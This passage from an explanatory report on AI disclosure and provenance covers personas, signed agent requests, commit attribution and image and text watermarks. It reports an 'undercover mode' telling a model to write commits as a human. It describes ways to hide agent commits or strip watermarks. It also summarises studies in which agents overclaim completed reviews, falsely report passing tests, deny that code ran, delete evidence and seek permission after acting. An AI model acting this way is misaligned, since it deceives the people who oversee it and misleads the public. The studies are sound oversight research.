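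Diep cautions that such experiments show how behaviour depends on the prompt but do not identify an internal cause. They are not enough to conclude that a model weighs honesty against obedience and picks obedience. Whatever the cause, Hollin should add the specific sentence and then measure the result, because the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another.

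### When a persona is legitimate

Personas are not wrong in themselves. People knowingly use AI companions, practise a language with an invented shopkeeper, or write a detective story in which a model plays the suspect. A persona is deceptive when the user doesn't know it is a persona and relies on the part that is false.

Hollin can call its agent Marta and give it a friendly tone. It shouldn't let Marta tell customers that she has worked there for twelve years, because that claim may lead a customer to trust her advice on a leaking pipe. One of the models in Diep's study, playing the neurosurgeon, described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, and in the same conversation acknowledged uncertainty and limits. The caution made the answers more sensible, but the training and experience that gave the patient a reason to trust them were still invented.

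Disclosure is harder for AI companions because the same question can be sincere or part of a role-play. A character in a user's story may ask a suspect played by the model whether he is human, and an honest answer would spoil the scene. But a user who has talked to a companion every night for months may lose track of what it is and ask the same question sincerely. If the context doesn't settle which is meant, the model should briefly step out of the role and offer to resume. This interrupts the story for a few seconds, but a false answer to a sincere question can affect what someone confides or pays for.

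An operator can make such interruptions rarer by displaying a permanent AI label on the screen, outside the fiction. The label lets the character stay in role more freely, but it doesn't justify denying that the system is an AI when the user is clearly asking sincerely.

### A website the agent visits

When an agent opens a web page, its software sends the site a user-agent string, the line at issue between Amazon and Perplexity. The sender can write anything there, so a spammer can copy the string that a respected company's agent uses. The string is useful when operators are honest, but it can't prove by itself who sent the request.

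A site can sometimes check an agent's claim to be an AI against the network address the request came from, if the agent's operator publishes a list of its servers' addresses. This fails for an agent that runs in a customer's own browser, because its requests come from the same home connection as hers.

Signed requests provide stronger evidence. The operator generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. For each request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature over selected parts, such as the receiving site's address, the current time and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone made the signature without the private key or altered the signed parts. An expiry time a minute or two away, together with a number that the site accepts only once, stops an eavesdropper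 from resending the request. The internet standard HTTP Message Signatures sets out a common format.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the operator's private key signed the request. It doesn't prove that an AI was in control, because one of the operator's staff could use the same key, or that the customer approved the purchase. The proof also depends on how well the key is protected. If an operator puts the same private key in every copy of an app, users can extract it and sign whatever they like, so the operator should either sign on its own servers or issue a separate key to each device.

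An agent identifier is a stable label for one agent or deployment, such as "Hollin bookings, agent 12". Anyone can copy a label, so it becomes useful when the operator signs it and a registry records who is responsible for it. A contractor who gets forty duplicate bookings from agent 12 can then complain to Hollin and block that agent without blocking Hollin's other agents. The model and prompt behind the label may change from month to month, which is why Hu and colleagues objected to relying on an agent's reputation. The label should therefore include a version, and the registry entry should name a company.

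| Signal | What the site learns if it checks | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the sender chose to declare | Whether the declaration is true |
| Signed request | That a holder of the operator's key signed it | Whether an AI was in control, and whether the customer consented |
| Signed identifier with a registry entry | Which deployment the operator says it is, and who is responsible | Whether it will behave as it did last month |

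None of these signals reveals an agent that sends an ordinary browser's string and no signature. Sites then have to infer automation from other traces, such as technical details of the browser and connection. This is called fingerprinting. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) apply fingerprinting at several layers to agents built on language models, which can solve anti-bot tests and mimic human behaviour.

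An email's claim to come from an AI system proves little by itself. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced a message he had received from a sender that introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance" with 24 hours to earn a few dollars. The sender said its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity. The disclosure was explicit, but a person could have typed it, and it did not tell Schneier whom to hold responsible.

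### Colleagues who read the code

Programmers save changes to a shared project as commits, each with a short message, and submit pull requests to ask the project's maintainers to review and accept them. Coding agents now make commits and submit pull requests too, and several identify themselves when they do. VelvetShark's *TIL*, a programmer's guide updated in November 2026, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ends each commit message with a line that begins "Co-Authored-By" and names the model. Readers of the project's history can see these lines, and software can count them.

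A user can turn off the attribution by adding `"attribution": false` to the tool's settings file. VelvetShark writes that the help is then "just between you and Claude". Earlier commits keep their credit. Versions before 2.1.281 ignore the entire settings file if it contains this setting, so users of those versions have to blank the separate fields for commits and pull requests instead.

An employer can take this choice away from its programmers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, individual users and projects cannot override settings that an organisation manages centrally. Hollin could therefore keep the credit line on or remove it for all its staff. Even if the line is kept on, an engineer can avoid it by copying the agent's code and committing it by hand.

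In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in a routine update, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported. A copy of one file, posted as *source dump of claude code*, contains an "undercover mode" for Anthropic staff. It instructs the model to leave out co-author lines and any mention that it is an AI, and to write commit messages "as a human developer would". The mode turns on automatically unless the software confirms that the project is on an internal list, and staff have no setting to force it off. Customers' copies of the tool don't include it.

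According to the comments in the file, the purpose is to prevent leaks of codenames, unreleased version numbers and other internal information. Critics objected that the instruction has an AI impersonate human developers in open-source projects. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* also cites an engineering blog's question about what else a tool might hide if it hides its identity in commits. Others thought the file was mostly about codenames.

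The stated purpose explains most of the list, and the concern is real, because the normal credit line names the model and could reveal one that Anthropic hasn't announced. But whatever the motive, the critics are right that protecting codenames doesn't require hiding the use of AI. With a fixed line such as "written with an AI coding tool", every codename would stay secret and maintainers would still know they were reviewing AI-assisted code.

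Credit lines can also name an AI that did not help. In April 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding its assistant Copilot as a co-author by default. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that the line appeared even on commits where Copilot had not helped, and for users who had disabled the AI features. A false credit could cost a programmer their job if their employer forbids AI tools and checks the commit history. Such errors also make the line less useful to everyone who relies on it, because a programmer who did use Copilot can now plausibly blame the editor.

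### How many AI-assisted commits go undisclosed

No study has measured the share of AI-assisted commits that carry no disclosure. Researchers can count the commits that agents sign, but to calculate that share they would also need to know how many unsigned commits were AI-assisted. *Agentic Much?* (2026) lists three reasons why counts of signed commits underestimate AI use: some agents don't sign, users can often turn the signature off, and some developers use an agent but commit by hand.

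*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both the disclosure of AI use and the use itself. In the median quantum-computing project studied, 0.57% of commits from January to September 2026 had a line crediting AI. In a separate survey of the quantum open-source community, 715 of 917 respondents, or 78%, reported using AI for quantum tasks. The first figure counts commits and the second counts people, so the gap between them doesn't show that nearly everyone is hiding their AI use.

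Suppose the 78% each write as many commits as everyone else and use AI for one commit in ten. AI then contributes to 7.8% of all commits, and about 93% of those are undisclosed. If they use it for one commit in a hundred, AI contributes to 0.78%, and only about 27% of those are undisclosed. The two counts are compatible with either rate of non-disclosure. They also miss people who disclose AI use elsewhere. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no co-author lines from coding agents in three cohorts of students' projects, and students who disclosed AI use did so in ordinary prose.

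*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports a 29.5% rate of explicit credit to AI in a sample of 14,300 commits. This rate can't be generalized to all commits, because about 95% of those in the sample mentioned AI in some way.

Detecting agents' unsigned commits from their content doesn't work well enough to make up for the missing signatures. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the signatures on commits from 1,226 projects and trained software to tell which commits came from agents. In 10,000 commits with the same mix as theirs, 590 would carry an agent's signature. The best detector would find about 293 of these and also flag about 590 commits without an agent's signature. Some of those without a signature might be agent work too, since the researchers had to label every commit without a recognised signature as human.

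The detectors mostly picked up verbosity. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size, their two main detectors ranked the agent's commit higher 54% and 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anyone who wants to hide an agent can therefore ask it for shorter messages and smaller changes. The researchers recommend that makers of coding agents record attribution when the commit is made, because no one can recover it reliably afterwards.

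Many maintainers ask for disclosure anyway. Of the AI policies that *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined in popular open-source projects, 48.8% require it and 46.6% give no guidance on it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reports that maintainers want disclosure mainly so they know how closely to review a change, and that contributors fear being treated differently if they admit to using AI. One project tries to address this fear by promising not to penalize AI use, while rejecting pull requests in which it suspects undisclosed use.

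Suspicion is a poor test of whether a contributor used AI. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines without any agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor insisted they had used AI only for autocompletion. The evidence doesn't show who was right. Including a question about AI use on the pull-request form is an easier and fairer way to start. In Li and colleagues' comparison, all eight non-quantum projects had such a question, but only three of the eleven quantum projects did. The median disclosure rate for pull requests was 4.56% in the non-quantum projects and 0.43% in the quantum ones. The projects differ in other ways too, so the form may explain only part of the gap.

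### Choosing between the model and the interface

A company like Hollin that intends to comply should make its main disclosure through the interface. A banner, or a recorded sentence at the start of a call, can satisfy Article 50 and reaches people who would never have asked whether they were dealing with an AI.

But a banner isn't included when a customer forwards the agent's advice to her neighbour, and people can forget it during a long conversation. It also fails if the model contradicts it. A customer who has seen the banner and still asks whether she is talking to an AI is probably unsure whether it applies to this conversation, and a reply that Marta is a real person will wrongly convince her that it doesn't.

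Hollin can guard against this in the harness. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, by Gros, Li and Yu, collects more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?", along with as many similar sentences for which a plain confirmation would be the wrong reply, and compares programs that tell the two apart. Hollin could run such a program on each incoming message and have the harness send a fixed sentence before the model's reply whenever the program detects the question. An instruction to stay in character would not affect that sentence. The program would miss a customer asking Marta whether she is married, so Hollin still needs Diep's line in the prompt and tests of the finished agent, with its real persona and many wordings.

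This arrangement depends on an operator that wants people to know they are dealing with an AI. A scammer won't show a banner or install a filter, which leaves only the developer's training, and Gausen and colleagues found less disclosure in their deception scenarios than in customer service. Wynne leaves open who should be responsible for closing the gap. Each party should be responsible for what it controls. Operators should answer for the interface, and developers should make sure that no system prompt can get a model to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

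A developer that runs the model on its own servers can back up the training with the same kind of filter, which the operator can't alter. The developer can't do this for a model that anyone can download, and whoever runs a copy can also retrain it to claim to be human.

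## Labelling AI-made content so that the label survives

A customer can ask Marta whether she is an AI, but a resident who sees one of Hollin's pictures on social media has nobody to ask, so the disclosure has to stay attached to the picture when it is shared.

Suppose Hollin's agent writes a notice about a burst main and generates a picture of a flooded street to go with it. Staff post both on social media, and a resident sees the picture on her phone. She will see no label if the generator never wrote a mark, if the platform removed the mark on upload, if the platform's software doesn't read that kind of mark, or if it reads the mark but displays nothing. Even if each of these four steps independently works 90% of the time, only about 66 of every 100 generated pictures will reach viewers with a label.

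### What the generator writes

An image generator can put a mark in the file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, or in the picture itself. The simplest metadata mark is an unsigned tag. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains one called Digital Source Type, which can record that an AI made the picture. Anyone with suitable editing software can change or delete the tag.

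Content Credentials are harder to falsify. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator's software creates a credential in four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, for example that a generative model created it, and which one.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes even one byte.
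3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, much as an agent's operator signs a web request.
4. It attaches the signature, a certificate in which an issuing authority names the key's owner, and usually a timestamp from an outside service.

A checking tool recomputes the file's hash, tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks whether the certificate came from an authority on its trusted list. If all three checks pass, the holder of the matching private key signed those statements about that file, and nobody has altered either since.

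The statements can still be false, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. If a Hollin employee signs a statement that he took a picture on Elm Street on Tuesday, the signature is valid whether or not he was there. A signature also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole credential, which leaves a file with no sign that it ever had one.

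The hash check also fails for honest users who compress a picture or save it in another format, because this changes the bytes even though the picture looks the same. The standard therefore also allows looser links between a credential and a picture, based on the picture's appearance or on a watermark. These survive compression, but an attacker may be able to craft a different picture that matches the same credential.

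An image watermark is a pattern of pixel changes too small to see, which a detector can find. It usually survives compression and the loss of all metadata. A determined attacker can remove it by using another generative model to redraw the picture. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) also saw Google's detector miss a generated image after someone had photographed it on a screen.

Some generators add none of these marks, or only a kind that few readers look for. In March 2026 Indicator found that Meta's image generator wrote the IPTC tag but did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. An earlier survey, which Nemecek, He and colleagues cite, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators. The most popular tools now do better. In September 2026, 15 of 17 test files from ten widely used generators contained a machine-readable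 mark.

### What the platform does with it

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made those 17 files for an experiment reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They used each of the ten tools to generate a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, where the tool allowed both. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts, waited 24 hours, and recorded which posts the platform had labelled. Then they downloaded what they could and looked for the original marks.

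Most of the marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors can read. A platform can read a mark before removing it on upload, so it can still label the picture. But when the resident downloads Hollin's picture and sends it to a neighbourhood group on another service, that service has nothing to read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels back into the files.

Incompatible formats explain many of the labels missing in March 2026, according to IPTC (2026). Instagram seemed to read the IPTC tag but not Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse. A picture from Meta's generator therefore went unlabelled on LinkedIn even though it carried the IPTC tag. Pinterest read both formats, but it recognised only the simpler credentials that OpenAI used, not Google's more complex ones. IPTC recommends that generators write both the tag and the credential, which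 would take little effort.

Finally, a platform may read the mark without showing users the result. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to reach, so people who scroll past the post won't see them.

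Indicator has twice tested the whole labelling process, from the AI generator to the platform's label. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. For the second audit, Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

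| Audit | Test material | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest did best on images, with 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files from three companies' tools | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about half; TikTok about a third; Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools, 59 uploads | Instagram 82%; YouTube 63%; TikTok 59%; X 41% |

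Labelling rates are rising, though the audits used different generators and the last one was small. Instagram's increase is probably real, since it labelled every file from Google's and OpenAI's tools in September after failing to read their credentials in March. Progress isn't steady, however, as YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's output in March but missed the only OpenAI video in the September test.

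In all three audits, the uploader wanted the label to appear or at least did nothing to prevent it. Real public posts are a harder test. Rijsbosch and colleagues also had experts examine 500 of them. The deepfakes the experts identified had a median of 160,000 views, and only 33% carried a label applied by the platform.

A viewer who suspects that an unlabelled picture is AI-made can upload it to a detector, if the company that made the generator offers one. In the August 2026 census, for which Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, most companies had either no detector or an imperfect one.

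Even a perfect detector of this kind covers only some generators. Google's detector looks for SynthID, the watermark Google developed for its own tools. OpenAI has adopted SynthID too, but its detector recognises only content made or edited with OpenAI's tools and, according to the EBU, doesn't yet accept video. Meta has a separate watermark, and Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's images after they were cropped. A journalist who wants to check the flooded street may have to try a dozen tools, and if none finds anything, she still can't rule out a generator that none of them covers.

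### Watermarks in text

Plain text has no place for metadata, so a mark that survives copying and pasting has to be in the choice of words. Researchers published the green-list method for doing this in 2023, and most later work builds on or departs from it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how the method works.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it scores every entry in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. With a green-list watermark, the software first uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed amount to every green token's score and then draws as usual. The split changes at each step, so a reader sees no pattern. Someone with the key can recreate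 every split and count how many tokens were green.

In text without the watermark, the share of green tokens should be close to the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The detector measures how far the count departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G is the number of green tokens found. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, which is how much the count typically varies by chance.

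Suppose Hollin's notice is 200 tokens long, roughly 150 words, and half the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text of that length would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, the z-score is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. By the normal approximation, only about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high, so the notice almost certainly carries the watermark.

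Suppose an editor then rewrites the notice, and only 110 of its 200 tokens are green. That gives z = 10 / 7.07 = 1.41, and about one unmarked passage in 13 would score at least that high by chance. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts needs a z of at least 2.33, or 117 green tokens here, so it would not flag the rewritten notice.

Length matters as much as the amount of editing. In a 1,600-token report with the same 55% of green tokens, the detector counts 880 where it expects 800. The standard deviation is 20, so z is 4 and the watermark is easy to detect. Claims that a rewrite "removes" a watermark therefore mean little unless the length of the text and the detector's threshold are also given.

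Raising the green scores usually changes the model's writing only slightly, but in computer code a less likely token may break the program. Later schemes avoid most of this distortion. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024 and on which Anthropic based the watermark in Claude, draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score that looks random, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is suspiciously high.

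In the setting that vendors report using, watermarking changes the source of the randomness in word choice but not the odds of each word. A model that would write "overcast" 55% of the time without the watermark still does so across many different passages. However, repeated answers to one prompt can become more alike.

The watermark is also weaker than in the worked example. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two small downloadable models. At a 1% false alarm rate, their detector caught 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. The watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, one model's test pass rate stayed the same and the other's fell by about three percentage points, but detection was barely better than guessing. A watermark therefore can't replace the missing credit lines on coding agents'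 commits.

A deployed system may do better than this, since the experiment used a simple detector, or it may do worse. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish their settings or matched samples of marked and unmarked output. *AI Watermarking* (2026) raises the same problem for images, where it is unclear how closely Google's and Meta's published schemes match the ones they use. Outsiders also can't confirm Anthropic's assurance that the watermark identifies no customer. A company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key fits, and the text would look no different.

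Most current Claude models mark their text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, though on six older ones the mark may fail if a developer changes the sampling settings. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and some business customers, can check for the mark, so Hollin's residents can't check a notice themselves. This restriction isn't technically necessary, because cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check but only the key's owner can create.

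Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a positive result can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a Hollin engineer writes a notice and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so all of it carries the watermark. If he only asks Claude to correct his punctuation, there may be too few changes for the watermark to be detected.

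### When a credential and a watermark disagree

A picture's credential and its watermark can contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues showed in an experiment with 500 generated images that one file can have a valid credential implying that a person made or edited it and also a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Nobody has to break any cryptography to do this, because the signature doesn't guarantee that the credential's statements are true or complete. The public Content Credentials checker displayed such a picture as edited by a human, with no mention of AI. It warned that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' own certificate, but a certificate from a trusted issuer would remove that warning.

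The proposed remedy is to read both marks and compare them:

| Credential | AI watermark | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Nothing either way |
| None, or invalid | Found | An AI probably generated the picture; its history is unknown |
| Valid | Not found | Only the signer's statements are available |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two marks agree |
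| Valid, doesn't disclose AI | Found | The marks conflict, and someone should investigate |

The researchers tested this on 3,500 images, 2,000 of which contained a conflict, and the method classified every image correctly. Some of the images had first been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The detector reported a match when more than 75% of the watermark's 256 bits were correct. An unmarked image matches about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold of 192 is eight standard deviations above that average. Even the worst-affected marked image had 90% of its bits correct.

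Those results depend on one unusually durable watermark in a laboratory. Editing could destroy a weaker watermark, and the joint check would then find no conflict with the misleading credential. The check is still worth adopting because it takes little extra work where both detectors already exist. OpenAI's public tool checks for both kinds of mark, and Google has added Content Credentials to the checks in Gemini. Such tools need to alert the user when the two results conflict, instead of reporting each result separately.

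### What the EU Code of Practice asks

*Watermarking* (2026) records that on 8 July the Commission found the voluntary Code of June 2026 adequate for the marking and labelling duties, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the Code's section for providers and 219 to its section for deployers.

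The drafters accepted that no single mark meets all the Act's requirements, so the Code generally calls for providers to use two. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that all content needs an imperceptible watermark, and any format that can hold metadata also needs signed metadata. Plain text needs only the watermark, with looser reliability requirements below 200 tokens. The detection rates above suggest that the exception for short text is realistic, but many public notices are short enough to fall under it.

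| Party | What signatories commit to | What is only encouraged or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata; keeping existing metadata marks when its system transforms a file; terms of use that forbid removing marks; a detector, usually free | A fuller history of the file; stored fingerprints or logs of output; detection of AI content that has lost its marks; marks built into the model itself |
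| Deployer | A visible label on deepfakes and on the public-interest text that the Act covers; a spoken notice where a visible one is impossible | The EU's own icon, since an equivalent label will do |
| Platform | No commitment as a carrier of other people's posts | Keeping metadata on upload; offering the icon in the upload form |

Providers also commit to making their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. IPTC (2026) quotes two options for doing this, either a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. With either option, a journalist would not have to upload the same file to a dozen detectors.

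The Code is weakest on platforms. The audits found that platforms discard marks, fail to read them and sometimes don't display them. Yet according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. The Code also leaves open who is liable when someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it lists prominent labels only as one possible measure.

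As a deployer, Hollin can avoid most of these failures. All four platforms in the September audit let users label their own posts, so Hollin's staff can select that option when they upload the image of the flooded street. The label then won't depend on whether the platform finds a hidden mark. Staff should also put the words "AI-generated image" inside the picture, where compression and re-uploading won't remove them. Someone could still crop the words out, so they should go over an important part of the scene, not in a corner.

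### Generators that leave no mark

Every measure so far depends on a company that controls the generator and is willing to mark its output. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight generator. The software around those parameters usually adds the watermark, either while sampling tokens or after finishing an image, and whoever runs a copy can skip that step. Nemecek, He and colleagues turned off the built-in watermark of Stable Diffusion XL, a downloadable image generator, simply so that their test images would contain only their own. A developer can instead train the model to mark its output without a separate step, but someone with a copy may be able to remove the mark with further training.

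The first draft of the Code would have imposed firm obligations on signatories that supply models. The final version only encourages them to build marking into the model, in line with Article 50, which puts the duty on the system's provider. During the drafting, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models, but these would do little to stop someone from running an altered copy at home to make false pictures of Hollin's reservoir.

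This limits what any labelling scheme can achieve. Suppose 80 of every 100 AI-made pictures come from generators that mark their output, and platforms label 61% of those, which was the overall rate in the September audit. Viewers then see labels on about 49 of the 100. If platforms labelled every marked picture, the number would rise only to 80. The other 20 are likely to include a large share of the deceptive pictures, because someone who wants to deceive has a reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark.

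For the same reason, a missing label is very weak evidence that a person made something. Suppose a newspaper receives 200 letters about the burst main, each 200 tokens long, and half are AI-written with a watermark the newspaper can test for. At the detection rates above, the detector flags 39 of the 100 AI-written letters and one of the 100 written by people. Of the 160 letters it doesn't flag, 61 are AI-written, or 38%, compared with 50% of all the letters. If only half of the AI-written letters carry that watermark, 45% of the unflagged letters are AI-written.

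Anyone who needs people to believe a genuine photograph should therefore provide positive evidence of where it came from. Nikon, Leica and Sony make cameras that can attach Content Credentials. If Hollin's engineers photograph a burst main with one and Hollin keeps the original file on its website, a journalist can check which key signed it and when. She must still decide whether to trust the signer, but she doesn't have to draw conclusions from a missing AI label.

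## Checking an agent's report against a record of its actions

Hollin's staff are better placed to check their agent's work than a journalist is to check a photograph, because the harness can record every action as it happens, while the journalist depends on whatever marks survive in the file. Without that record, the staff have only the agent's final report, and research from 2026 shows that such reports often overstate how much the agent did.

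### How often final reports mislead

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent has to review a folder of files. The two document tasks are turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The three code tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Every folder was small enough for the models to process whole, and nothing was broken or missing, so the agents could have finished each task. The prompt included a request for the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

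The researchers ran twelve models, normally 20 times on each task, for 1,140 runs in total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Even by this generous measure, the agent missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

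The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which shows what the missing work cost:

| Coverage and what the agent reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Missed files and disclosed the gap | 152 | 76.8% |
| Missed files and left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that did review every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, but their readers knew that someone still had to review the remaining files.

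These counts also show that agents' claims of completeness are unreliable. Even if all 366 agents that covered every file claimed to have done so, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) were true.

A checker that looks only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 as more honest than Claude Opus 5. Grok falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, and Opus did so in 36 of 61. But Grok failed to mention the unfinished work in another 54 runs, which Opus never did. Counting false claims and omissions, 76% of Grok's incomplete runs were misleading, compared with 59% of Opus's, the lowest share of any model. In incomplete runs, more capable Claude and GPT models were no more honest than weaker models in the same family. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

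Hollin shouldn't expect the same rates for its customer-service agent, which mostly makes short, separate changes. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly using Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. The results are a closer guide to long jobs, such as asking an agent to go through 300 complaint files and summarise the causes.

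### Which omissions matter

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with action logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions from developers' everyday work. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report made four claims. A model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

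Most of these omissions are harmless. An agent that fixes a bug may open twenty files, search for a function's name and run the tests five times, but the developer only needs to know what changed and whether the last test passed. A report that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log. The share of actions left out is also a poor warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

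An omission matters when the reader would have acted differently had they known. Hollin's staff would want to hear about a failed change, a change nobody requested, or an action they can't undo. Requiring agents to report every irreversible action would add little reading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that matched a pattern for irreversible actions, such as deleting a whole folder, among 355,942 actions in 5,475 sessions, so at most about one report in five would get longer.

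Skipped steps are also worth reporting. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans, and the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. The comparison is coarse because it uses only six types of action, such as reading and writing. Still, if Hollin's agent plans to back up 300 records before changing them and then skips the backup, staff can't count on its report to show this.

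Nearly a third of the claims in these reports were about outcomes, such as "All tests pass". When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found an agent that had made this claim but had only searched the test files, never run them. Another agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared project, but its log ended with a status check. Both agents had done related work, so a reader who skimmed the logs might have found their claims plausible.

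In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer noticed a problem and corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even though episodes of all kinds became less frequent. In the few episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3%.

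This count leaves out every false report that the developer believed, and those missing cases may well be the worse ones. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 experienced users and found that the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, though the study covered many kinds of failure, not just false reports. The two studies of coding sessions also aren't independent, because over a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used come from the same public collection as the 5,851.

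### When the agent had the facts

An agent may leave a problem out of its report because it never detected it, but that explains only some omissions. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents a routine data task in a folder containing an untrusted program file. The file had the same name as a standard component of the programming language, so ordinary commands could run it by accident. Its hidden code only wrote a marker file.

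The hidden code ran in 62 of 90 trials. Only 13 of those 62 agents mentioned the security problem in their final reports, and three of the 13 denied that the code had run. In one of these three cases, independent logs recorded 19 runs. Yet 46 of the 62 agents had shown some awareness of the risk in what they wrote during the task, and 28 had explicitly identified how the file could take the component's place.

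In ten of the 62 trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker file, sometimes by saving its own output in the same place, so inspecting the folder afterwards would not have been enough either. The researchers could still reconstruct events because a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded every change to the files.

Using simulated tasks, *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) examines 1,081 cases in which an agent using one of three models took an unauthorised action after reading the fact that made it unauthorised. Some agents then asked for permission as though they hadn't acted yet. When the request was refused, the agent could report that it had been unable to complete the task, although the action had already succeeded. Agents made false reports after 70% of the violations in which they asked permission afterwards and 8% of the others.

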